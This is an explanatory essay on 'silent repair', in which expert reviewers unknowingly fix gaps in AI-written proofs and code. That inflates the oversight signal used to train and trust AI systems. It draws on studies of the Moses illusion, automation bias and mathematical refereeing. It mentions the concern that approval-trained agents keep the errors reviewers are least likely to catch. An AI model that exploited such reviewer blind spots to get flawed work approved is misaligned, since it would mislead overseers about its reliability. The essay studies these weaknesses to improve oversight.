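# How expert reviewers can repair flawed AI work without noticing

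## What it means to repair work while reviewing it

Reviewers read work in order to judge it. Referees review proofs for journals, and programmers review one another's code before it goes into a product. As they read, reviewers usually ignore typos, work out what unexplained symbols must mean, and fill in steps that the author thought too obvious to write down. Most of this is harmless and some of it is necessary, since a proof with every step spelled out would be too long to read.

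Sometimes a reviewer treats a flaw in the same way. A *silent repair* occurs when a reviewer unknowingly supplies or corrects something the work needs, then judges the corrected version. The approval applies to that version, which only the reviewer has seen.

This matters more when the author is an AI system, because developers use reviews of its work for more than deciding whether to accept it, such as training. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an answer and receives a score, which can come from reviewers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts score AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these scores,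 then used its scores to reward the model that writes the proofs.

Ordinary users supply scores too. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, offers programmers suggestions as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the suggestion model on which suggestions people accept and which they reject. Pressing the Tab key to accept a suggestion is a very short review. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a similar method for another of the company's coding models.

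Reviews also help people decide how far to trust a system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan under which AI agents would do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe to release. The research would estimate the probability that the new system is not covertly pursuing its own goals, and people would rely on that estimate when deciding whether to deploy the system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents for human approval, the mistakes that remain will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They support this with reasoning and examples of errors in current models, but do not measure it.

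The *oversight signal* is the scores, approvals and comments that developers take from review for either purpose. If reviewers silently repair what they read, the signal is more favourable than the work deserves.

### Four responses to a flaw

Silent repair is easy to confuse with three other things a reviewer may do on meeting a flaw.

In an *open repair*, the reviewer notices the flaw, fixes it and records the fix. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked about thirty expert mathematicians to referee AI-written solutions to ten research problems. One solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, found the mathematics correct on that reading, and recorded both the reading and the finding in their assessment. Anyone who doubts the reading can check it.

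In a *miss*, the reviewer simply overlooks the flaw and puts nothing in its place. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. An assessment that is simply wrong gives a reviewer little to repair, so most of the uncaught errors were probably misses, though the counts cannot rule out that some experts trusted the system's judgment.

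*Deference* means accepting a step because of who or what produced it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in transcripts from an earlier experiment, where people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chat model. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they exchanged no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model, though nobody observed this deference directly. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can lead a person to defer on a particular step.

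The nearest thing to a recorded case of silent repair comes from AI reviewers. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to language models and checked the solutions with Prover9, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. One solution started from two facts, shortened here to "operational" and "dispensers", and concluded "controlled". The puzzle contained a rule linking the three, but the solution did not cite it, and without the rule the conclusion does not follow. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language models used as judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a "gap-filling bias", in which the judges implicitly supplied the missing rule. That is a plausible reading of one worked case, but a judge that never looked for the rule would also have accepted the step.

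Some reviews are neither silent nor open repairs. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) sorts the written reasoning of AI evaluators into three kinds. In one of them, "forced rationalization", the evaluator notices something odd and then invents a justification for it. The evaluator has noticed too much for this to be a silent repair, but it does not record a flaw as it would in an open one. The sorting is rough, since a language model did it and agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100.

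### A worked example

Take the equation x² = x and two claims about it.

- Claim A: the only positive solution is 1.
- Claim B: the only real solution is 1.

Suppose an author offers the same proof for each: "divide by x".

Dividing both sides by x turns x² = x into x = 1. The division is valid for every number except 0, so both proofs need the statement "x is not 0", and neither contains it. The statement follows from Claim A's restriction to positive numbers, but it doesn't follow from Claim B, which covers all real numbers. Claim B is false because 0² = 0, which makes 0 a second solution that the division discards.

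A reader experienced in algebra might see "divide by x", think "fine, x is not 0" and move on. This reader would pass both claims. Every reader of Claim A has to supply the missing statement that x is not 0, but this reader's mistake was to supply it without checking what justifies it. Even their correct verdict on Claim A was partly luck, because they would have passed it with the word "positive" removed.

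The proof of Claim A contains an *acceptable omission*, a missing step that the intended reader can supply by routine means without changing the claim. The proof of Claim B rests on a *false step*. Adding sentences cannot fix it, and the only way to make the proof work is to change the claim, for instance by turning Claim B into Claim A.

In a slightly different setting, the same words, "divide by x", can leave a *genuine gap*, which is a missing but necessary step that routine work does not supply. Two events are independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Some events in probability theory turn out to be independent of themselves, so the probability x of such an event satisfies x = x². An author who divides by x concludes that the event is certain to happen. That may well be true, but the author has not ruled out x = 0, and doing so can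 be the hardest part of the problem.

Reviewers can't tell an omission from a gap by the wording, so they need another test. Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees who found an error or gap to judge whether a mathematician in the field could be relied on to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the solution needed minor revisions, and if not, major ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a similar test in its instructions for an AI proof checker. The checker should flag a step when the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill in the justification by standard methods alone.

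The referees' reports contain all three kinds of problem. In one solution, a referee found a step unclear, but it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks, so the omission was acceptable. Another solution relied on a cited paper for its main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee thought the approach would work, but only with much more argument, so this was a genuine gap. A third solution depended on a false lemma, for which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample.

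Which steps count as routine depends on the reader. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) sets out two marking schemes for the same university-level proofs. One imitates undergraduate marking and calls for step-by-step derivations, while the other allows a proof to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The same proof can therefore lose marks for an omission under one scheme but not the other.

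Mistaking a false step for an omission is the more serious error, and automated graders make it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader gave partial credit to proofs that relied on a false general claim, describing the problem as "missing justification". This is the same mistake as thinking Claim B only needs a line about x not being 0, though it isn't silent repair, because the grader noticed a problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) guards against this mistake by making an AI judge attempt the repair in writing and grade it as unnecessary, one line, nontrivial or impossible. On Claim B, the attempt would fail as soon as the judge tried to say why x cannot be 0.

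### Judging the conclusion and judging the work

A reviewer can check whether the conclusion is true or whether the work, as written, establishes it. Shao and colleagues give this difference as a reason for checking whole proofs instead of final answers, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or through errors that happen to cancel.

Silent repair often does no harm to the first answer. A capable reviewer tends to repair towards the truth, so the version they approve is frequently correct, and someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds has lost little. The second answer suffers because the author gets credit for the reviewer's contribution. Whoever wrote Claim A may have seen that x is positive and thought it too obvious to mention, or they may divide by x whenever they see one. The second kind of author will lose the solution 0 from every equation that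 has it, and the approval doesn't show which kind wrote Claim A. Anyone who means to use the author's next piece of work without checking it needs to know, because no reviewer will be there to fill in a missing line.

A similar separation appears in research mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes eleven preprints from OpenAI, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, an AI proof checker that Liu presents as one of the group's own systems, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had overlooked. The main conclusions survived revision, so the mistakes made little difference to a reader interested in the theorems. But a reader who relied on the internal review to estimate how often the system writes a sound proof would have counted eleven out of eleven instead of zero.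 Liu does not record how the mistakes got past that review, so we can't tell whether the cause was repair, misses or deference.

Machine checking can establish that a theorem is true even when the written proof people read has a gap. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, and OpenAI released Lean proofs for a separate set of ten results in August 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepts these as checkable proofs of the statements encoded in them, but warns against concluding that human reviewers have independently reconstructed every ordinary written proof.

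Referees can separate whether a claim is true from whether a solution proves it when they set out to. One solution that Abouzaid and colleagues received stated a key fact as known and cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact "probably true" and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it. They still treated the missing proof as a major gap, and the editors rejected the solution. The referees' belief in the fact came from their own work, and they did not credit it to the author. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) applies the same rule to people or models restating someone else's argument. A complete restatement keeps the argument's gaps, and premises added to fill them count against it.

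Reviewers still have reason to be generous. *The Psychology of Peer Review*, a post on a university mathematics site, describes a referee who received a theorem whose statement lacked a hypothesis that the proof used explicitly. The referee built a counterexample to the literal statement, and the journal rejected the paper. The omission was like stating Claim B and then writing "since x is positive, divide by x" in the proof. The author plainly knew what was needed, so rejection looks like the wrong response. The referee could have been generous without staying silent, by approving the paper on the condition that the author add the missing hypothesis to the statement. That would have repaired the theorem openly and left an accurate record of the slip.

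### How much of this anyone has measured

Silent repair is a hypothesis about what goes wrong when people review AI work. It draws on research in several fields, including mathematics education, automation bias, code review, peer review and the testing of AI judges, most of which was designed to study something else. Some parts of the hypothesis are well supported. For example, *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) reports a finding by Weber and Mejía-Ramos that one of the two main ways of reading a proof is to go through it step by step, filling in missing details where necessary. This shows that readers supply steps, but not that they fail to notice doing so or that they approve flawed work as a result. There is even less evidence about AI in particular. Recchia and colleagues found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems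 more capable than themselves.

Few studies measure silent repair directly, partly because it is hard in practice to distinguish from other ways of missing a flaw. Researchers usually run a *planted-error study*, in which they give reviewers work containing known flaws and count how many the reviewers detect. A reviewer who repairs a flaw without noticing gives the same approval as one who skims past it or one who trusts the author. Written reasons only partly solve this problem. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs with human grades, had to justify each verdict in writing, but they could not mention a step they never noticed adding.

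A better test would ask reviewers, after they approve a proof, to write out the argument they approved. If their version includes the missing step, they supplied it at some point. If it has the same gap as the original, they missed it, and if they can say only that the author seemed reliable, they deferred. But a reviewer may supply the step, or notice its absence, only when asked to write. That would make the results unreliable, but it also suggests that an *assumption list*, a written record of every premise or step the reviewer had to add to make the work valid, might reveal some repairs that would otherwise go unnoticed.

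## Why capable readers miss flaws: filling in and deferring

A capable reader can miss a flaw by filling in or by deferring. A reader who fills in knows the subject well enough that the right version comes to mind in place of the one on the page. This can happen whoever wrote the text. A reader who defers accepts the author's version because the author seems to know better. Deferring requires no knowledge of the subject, and it should weaken if someone changes the author's name.

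Psychologists have studied both filling in and deferring, mostly in separate experiments and with material much simpler than a proof or a program. When the flaw is a single wrong word, it is easier to work out how readers missed it.

### Moses and the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", often despite knowing that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion.

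*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then included four with a wrong name or detail. People who knew the facts still answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong. In a second study, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements with the wrong name first ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether each was true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. In a third study, more people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when the name was "Nixon".

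People aren't simply skipping the name, or they would miss Nixon as often as they miss Moses. A common explanation is *partial matching*, in which readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. In the Moses question, animals, an ark and a male leader from the Bible are apparently enough.

Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the wrong name in the Moses question and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Those readers would know they had made a repair and keep quiet about it, which is a different problem from silent repair. Some participants were told to answer literally, so that the right response was "can't say", and others to overlook small slips and answer "two". If people normally notice the slip and choose to ignore it, answering literally should be easier because it saves them a step, but errors and response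 times suggested it was harder.

Speckmann and Unkelbach's results make politeness an even less plausible explanation. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included "can't say" as an option, and the instructions explained when to choose it. On the 20 distorted questions, students gave the Moses answer about ten times on average and chose "can't say" about eight times. They chose "can't say" only about twice on the 20 sound questions, so they evidently understood what it was for. In later experiments, paying people according to their answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

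More time doesn't fully fix this either. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked 100 people questions such as who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Participants first had five seconds to answer while also holding a pattern of crosses in memory. They then answered the same question again with no time limit. Their final answers were right for 92% of the sound questions. For the distorted ones, 20.4% of first answers and 35.9% of final answers were right, and in about 63% of cases participants were wrong both times.

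Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Beucler and colleagues cite Speckmann and Unkelbach, who in their second experiment asked participants for the underlying facts afterwards. Excluding the questions where people did not know the fact lowered the rate of Moses answers only from 54% to 52%.

#### Whether this is silent repair

A reader who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark appears to have corrected the question without saying so, because "two" is the right answer for Noah. In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, 86% of participants' first-attempt errors on distorted questions were answers that would have been right for the undistorted question. Participants rarely picked the other wrong answer or said they did not know.

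But partial matching doesn't require the reader to think of Noah. A reader could accept Moses as a good enough fit and miss the error without correcting it. The evidence for this is mixed.

Beucler and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their quick first answers. Confidence averaged 90.3% when people correctly answered a sound question and 72.1% when they got a distorted one wrong. The gap suggests that people who fell for the illusion had registered something odd, and the researchers infer that the idea of Noah was active in their minds to some degree. This doubt was weakest on the questions that fooled the most people.

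Memory tests suggest that at least some readers take a distorted sentence as it stands instead of mentally correcting it. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who read distorted questions and overlooked the distortion did worse when later asked for the correct fact. Readers who had mentally replaced Moses with Noah would have just rehearsed the right name, so they ought to have done better.

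The Moses illusion therefore shows that readers can know a fact and still not use it to check a sentence, even with a warning, unlimited time and some money at stake. It doesn't show how often they supply the correction.

#### What makes the illusion weaker

Readers catch more flaws under some conditions. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, participants fell for misleading questions less often when the font was hard to read. They also answered fewer sound questions correctly, so the font seems to have made them warier of all questions without making them better at telling sound ones from misleading ones. Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch distortions more often when distortions are more common.

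Neither experiment involved AI, but both are discouraging for anyone reviewing the output of a good AI system. It writes fluent, tidy prose, and its errors become rarer as it improves. If the same effects hold for proofs and code, reviewers will be least alert when most of what they read is right.

### Experts in their own field

Most people have thought about Noah only now and then. A specialist reviewing work in their own field has met the relevant facts hundreds of times, so one might expect them to notice an error.

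Expertise partly protects readers from missing errors. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both subjects and asked them to watch for errors, which some of the questions contained. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. An article in The Conversation gives a biology example, which asks how many atoms of oxygen go with water's "two atoms of helium" instead of hydrogen. Students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

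The underlining makes it unlikely that the students failed to see the words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts often use a shortcut to judge whether something is true, without retrieving the fact. People keep using the shortcut because it usually works.

The participants were graduate students answering short factual questions, so the result doesn't show how a senior referee would handle a forty-page proof. The kind of flaw also matters. "Helium" contradicts something a biologist knows, which gives the biologist a chance to notice it, but a missing step in a proof may contradict nothing. In the proof that divides by x without saying why x cannot be 0, every line looks familiar to someone who knows algebra, and no word is wrong. Cantor and Marsh's finding that expertise helps may therefore apply more to false statements than to missing ones, which these experiments didn't test.

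### Reading what ought to be there

Proofreading is a closer parallel to review, because the reader's whole task is to find errors. Familiarity can make those errors easier or harder to find, depending on where it comes from.

Students who spend half an hour writing an essay and proofread it twenty minutes later catch fewer errors in it than in an essay they have never seen. A typical error is "student like" for "student life". The writer knows what the sentence is meant to say and apparently reads that instead of what is on the page. This is the most literal kind of filling in, although some writers may have skimmed past the word.

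By contrast, students who first read a clean copy of someone else's essay later catch more errors when proofreading that essay than when proofreading an unfamiliar one. A version of the experiment with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading suggested that writers miss errors because they are extremely familiar with the text, not because they wrote it.

So knowing how a text should go may help a reader spot departures from it, up to a point. A reviewer who has recently studied a standard argument may be like the student with the clean copy, while one who has taught it every year for two decades may be more like the student rereading their own essay. If the comparison holds, more experience may not always make a reviewer better at spotting flaws. The comparison is speculative, though, because a proof has a logical structure that a typo in an essay does not.

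### Deferring to a machine

The readers discussed so far had little reason to think that the author knew better than they did. Most research on deference is about readers who do have such a reason. Reviewers can defer to people, such as a mathematician with a distinguished record, but the experiments here concern deference to machines.

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. One reviewer might approve a false lemma because an AI system stated it confidently. Another might miss the lemma because they trusted an automated checker and read only the passages it highlighted. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes the second error in people searching text, images or video with AI help. As they tire, some start looking only at what the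 system has marked.

Deferring is often reasonable. If someone would be right 55% of the time alone and their adviser is right 75% of the time, they do best to follow the adviser unless they can tell when it is wrong. But deferring is a problem when the person's job is to review the adviser. A reviewer who always agrees will also be right 75% of the time, but their approval adds no information.

Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for an answer and a judge decided whether to believe it. The researchers assigned the model the correct answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the rest. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, which lowered their accuracy. A real adviser is seldom wrong half the time, so an experiment like this makes deference look worse than it usually is. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how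 people respond to a model that gives its own honest answer and is usually right.

### What happens when people question the model

Their first study recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The questions were meant to be hard for anyone without specialist knowledge. Participants gave an answer and a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, and then revised their answer if they wished. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

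Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation, slightly better than chance, and 71% of the time afterwards. Copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

The probability participants placed on the model's answer rose from about 53% to about 81%. Filling in can't explain much of this rise, because participants knew too little about the questions to have a correct version in mind to substitute. Most of the rise must have come from the conversation, whether because the model persuaded them or because they went along with it.

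The participants were still somewhat critical, moving less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them still finished with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant could have reached it by agreeing. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. The other 12 were a mixture of slips, outside knowledge and luck.

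Those 40 conversations are evidence that someone without expertise can sometimes find a model's mistake. But this depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo contradicted itself when questioned, whereas a system with a consistent but false belief would give the same wrong answer each time.

#### Showing both sides

Before the conversation, Recchia and colleagues also had half of the participants read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer. They hoped that seeing a case for the alternative would stop people from settling too early on the model's answer.

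These participants did move less towards the model's answer. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than people who had not seen the arguments. Overall, though, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, finishing at 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The gain on the model's mistakes also came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

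Participants who read both arguments also did worse on a measure of how well their stated probabilities matched the truth. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other participants' confident deference to a model that was usually right, which scores well on average. A reviewer who wants accurate probabilities across all the questions may need a different procedure from one who wants to catch the model's errors. Catching the errors matters more when judging an AI system's work.

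### When research makes people surer

A limitation of the first study is that participants could consult only the model. The second study gave its participants internet access, more time and better pay. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each question before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, again after reading them, and a final time after about twenty minutes of online research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

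Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists did not help, as the group with them scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful to a non-expert, so we can conclude little from this about what good guidance would do.

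After twenty minutes of research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people grew more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. For example, a wrong answer about evidence law could cite a real rule but apply it to a situation the rule doesn't cover. Someone who looked up the rule and found it worded just as the model said could feel reassured.

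These participants started out believing the model, checked it in a way that was unlikely to change their minds, and became more convinced. This is more than deference, which would mean accepting the answer without checking it. It also differs from filling in, because nothing suggests that they were correcting the model's reasoning as they read. The same thing could happen to a reviewer who starts by trusting a proof and checks only the steps that are easy to check.

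A small comparison group makes the participants' research look even less effective. Ten people answered the questions using web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as people who also had GPT-4's answer, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study. If web research alone gets someone to 73% and the model alone gets 75%, a person who combined them well should be able to beat both scores, unless web research and the model tend to fail on the same questions. The main participants did not beat both. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group was very small and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

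Neither study used subject experts, so we can't tell from them how a specialist would have done. Both also used models that are now far behind the best available. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so deferring to them is more sensible on average, but people also get less practice at noticing their mistakes.

### Success that came from the reviewer's own knowledge

Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model did better on two sets of difficult questions than the model alone or people working without it. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by questioning the model closely and asking it for specific facts.

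Recchia and colleagues saw signs of deference in these transcripts. On factual questions, longer conversations were linked to wrong answers, both in the original experiment and in a repeat. This link weakens the case for skilful questioning, but it doesn't prove that people answered what they knew and otherwise went along with the model, because the longer conversations may have been about harder questions.

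With that strategy, a team can outperform both of its members without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, as long as the person knows some things the model doesn't. The advantage shrinks as models learn more and would disappear once a model knew everything the person knew. This explanation covers only the factual questions. Participants also outperformed the model on the other set, which tested understanding of long passages, and they may have contributed a different kind of skill there.

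A review process can therefore score well on its verdicts because reviewers replace the model's answer with their own when they know better. That score doesn't show that the process will work on questions outside the reviewers' knowledge.

### Specialists doing their usual work

People who know their subject seem less prone to automation bias when their tasks are realistic. Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why studies of AI advice disagree so much about this bias. They list nine studies that found it and four that did not, though their breakdown of the first group adds up to ten. Five of those ten tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant training on tasks unlike their normal work. The other three tested experts on realistic tasks and found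 much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

The pattern is clear for such a small collection, but the studies differ in several ways at once. Compared with online workers, the specialists knew more, cared more about the result and used a tool built for their job. Ziadeh and Knoche emphasise motivation, because online workers earn more by finishing quickly and so have little reason to examine the advice. The tasks also differed. Most of the studies that found bias used predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis.

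Recchia and colleagues' second study raises some doubt about motivation as the main cause. Its participants were hand-picked, worked for weeks and, in the second wave, earned more for correct answers. They still became surer of wrong answers, and they lacked knowledge of the subject. That fits the idea that specialists resist bad advice because they can see what is wrong with it, but the survey's studies can't separate this explanation from motivation.

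When reviewers form their own view may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on a system more when they see its recommendation before they have formed a view, so deciding first might help. Specialists often form a view from the raw data out of habit. A referee reading a new proof usually can't, because there is nothing to look at until the author supplies an argument.

### What expertise might do to each

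Expertise probably weakens deference, because someone who can check a step has less reason to take it on trust. The studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey are consistent with this. Experts will still sometimes defer, because research is specialised enough that an expert on one part of a paper may be a novice on the next.

The effect of knowledge on filling in is harder to predict. Filling in requires some knowledge, since a person who has never heard of Noah cannot put him in Moses's place. More knowledge helped Cantor and Marsh's graduate students catch false statements, but it could make a missing step harder to notice. An expert sees at once how one line leads to the next and may not notice that the author never explained it, whereas a beginner who can't see the connection has to stop and may ask about it. If so, the best-qualified reviewers would be the least likely to accept a false claim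 because a machine made it, but the most likely to repair a gap without noticing.

No experiment described here tests that directly, and experience has mixed effects on how well people notice things. During a simulated abdominal operation, medical students were better than experienced anaesthetists at spotting unusual head movements. The anaesthetists who missed the movements had nothing to fill in. But in *Don't overthink it*, experts checking diagrams of business processes reported more nonexistent errors than novices did. The researchers suggest that the diagrams were too simple for the experts, who expected to find more defects than there were.

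Those experts were looking for defects and read ambiguities as errors. A referee who expects a proof to work may read the same sort of ambiguity in the author's favour. How a reviewer interprets an unclear step could therefore depend as much on their expectations as on their knowledge.

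## How mathematicians handle gaps in human proofs

A referee who meets an unclear step in a mathematics paper usually has good reason to expect it to work, because authors leave steps out on purpose. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, treats these omissions as a normal part of writing for other mathematicians. Fallis also distinguishes steps the author worked through but left out of the text from steps the author never worked through but trusts would hold, though the two look the same on the page.

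Authors have to learn how much detail to leave out of a proof. Sørensen, Andersen and Johansen, in *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians*, studied a paper by a new PhD student and a co-author. The two spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft, partly to suit its readers. Even experienced authors can misjudge what readers will find easy. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, repeats an old joke that if von Neumann calls something obvious, a genius can prove it in three months.

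### How referees decide what to check

Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about peer review in mathematics, 87 of them journal editors and the rest publishers' staff. He also collected 100 technical reports, in which referees assess whether a paper's proofs are correct. Most papers get only one such report, and a typical referee spends eight to ten hours on it.

Many interviewees said they look for the outline of a paper's argument, decide where it is most likely to fail and read those places closely, rather than reading line by line. One said that if they had already thought about a problem, they would open a 70-page paper at page 37, because they knew the difficulty had to be there. Greiffenhagen cites earlier interviews in which Andersen heard much the same from seven mathematicians. They compared each result with what they already knew and usually checked the details only when something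 looked surprising or suspicious.

In practice, referees tend to accept a gap when they are confident they could fill it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees never checks some parts of a paper because they seem so plausible that "I could do them if I wanted". Another had recently reviewed a paper of about 34 pages, found the first part excellent and simply believed the second. That is closer to deference than to repair, since the referee filled no gaps and relied on the quality of the first part.

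One editor described a habit that comes closer to silent repair. The editor prefers young referees because older ones, when they reach a lemma they can see how to prove, tend to move on without reading the author's proof. If that proof were wrong, such a referee would approve the lemma based on their own argument and credit the author for it, without realizing that the paper needed it. The editor was describing a general tendency, though, and mentioned no case in which the unread proof was faulty.

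When referees cannot fill an omission, they ask the author about it. They rarely find an outright mistake that ruins a result. More often they get stuck at a gap. One interviewee called this the natural type of mistake, where everything is clear before and after the gap and the argument gets across by a miracle. Referees may not know how serious a gap is. One said so in a report, and another withdrew an objection in the second round, no longer sure why they had raised it.

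The best-known example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Nick Katz sat through a lecture course on the proof without noticing a fundamental flaw. Later, as one of the referees, he checked the written proof and emailed Wiles frequent questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed the flaw. We can't tell whether Katz had mentally filled in the step during the lectures or had just missed it.

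Referees usually know who wrote the paper, and they check work by established mathematicians less closely than work by recent PhD students. They extend this trust mainly to work in the author's own area, and they watch for errors from authors known to be sloppy. Editors defend this as a sensible use of scarce time. They also hold the author responsible for errors, and an author whose published work turns out to be wrong may lose some standing.

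### Steps that readers supply for themselves

Interviews about refereeing depend on what people remember doing. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) instead observed eight mathematicians thinking aloud as they judged arguments in number theory. None of them did research in that field. Weber presented the first four arguments as student work and the rest as submissions a mathematician might send to an expository journal.

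On 225 occasions, a mathematician read a statement they could reasonably judge. They accepted it immediately and without comment 122 times, rejected it 20 times and could not decide 6 times. In the remaining 77 cases, they were unsure at first, then accepted the statement after finding a reason of their own.

Those reasons varied in strength. The mathematicians produced what amounted to a short proof in 15 cases, gave an informal argument in 33, and relied on examples in 19. One statement was that 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. A mathematician tried the power 2, got 10, decided that the statement seemed fine and carried on. The statement is true, but one example doesn't prove it.

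The mathematicians knew they were supplying reasons in these 77 cases. In an ordinary review, however, nobody asks the referee to think aloud, and an approval alone would not show that they had added anything. The 122 immediate acceptances are harder to interpret. Some of the statements may have needed no explanation. In other cases, the mathematician may have supplied a reason too quickly to notice, or skimmed past the step. Weber acknowledges that thinking aloud cannot reveal unconscious reasoning.

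One of the student arguments contained a gap that everyone saw. The student wanted to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. They wrote n × n = 3x and immediately concluded that 3 divides n. This step relies on a theorem the student did not mention: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The theorem is needed because the same reasoning fails for numbers that aren't prime. For example, 4 divides 6 × 6 but does not divide 6.

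All eight mathematicians noticed that this theorem would fill the gap. Five nevertheless judged the proof invalid, two accepted it with reservations, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned. They agreed about the mathematics but weren't sure whether the student was entitled to use the theorem without stating it.

### How far experts agree

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos et al., 2013) reports substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians about whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to say that it was, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

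The researchers also showed participants a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting the argument. Most participants who had accepted the argument did not change their minds. If they had missed the problem, we would expect more of them to reconsider. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but the result looks more like a disagreement about standards than an oversight.

Experts agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting the conventional proofs and rejecting an argument based only on empirical evidence. They were divided on the other two, a computer-assisted proof that 62% accepted and a visual proof that 39% accepted.

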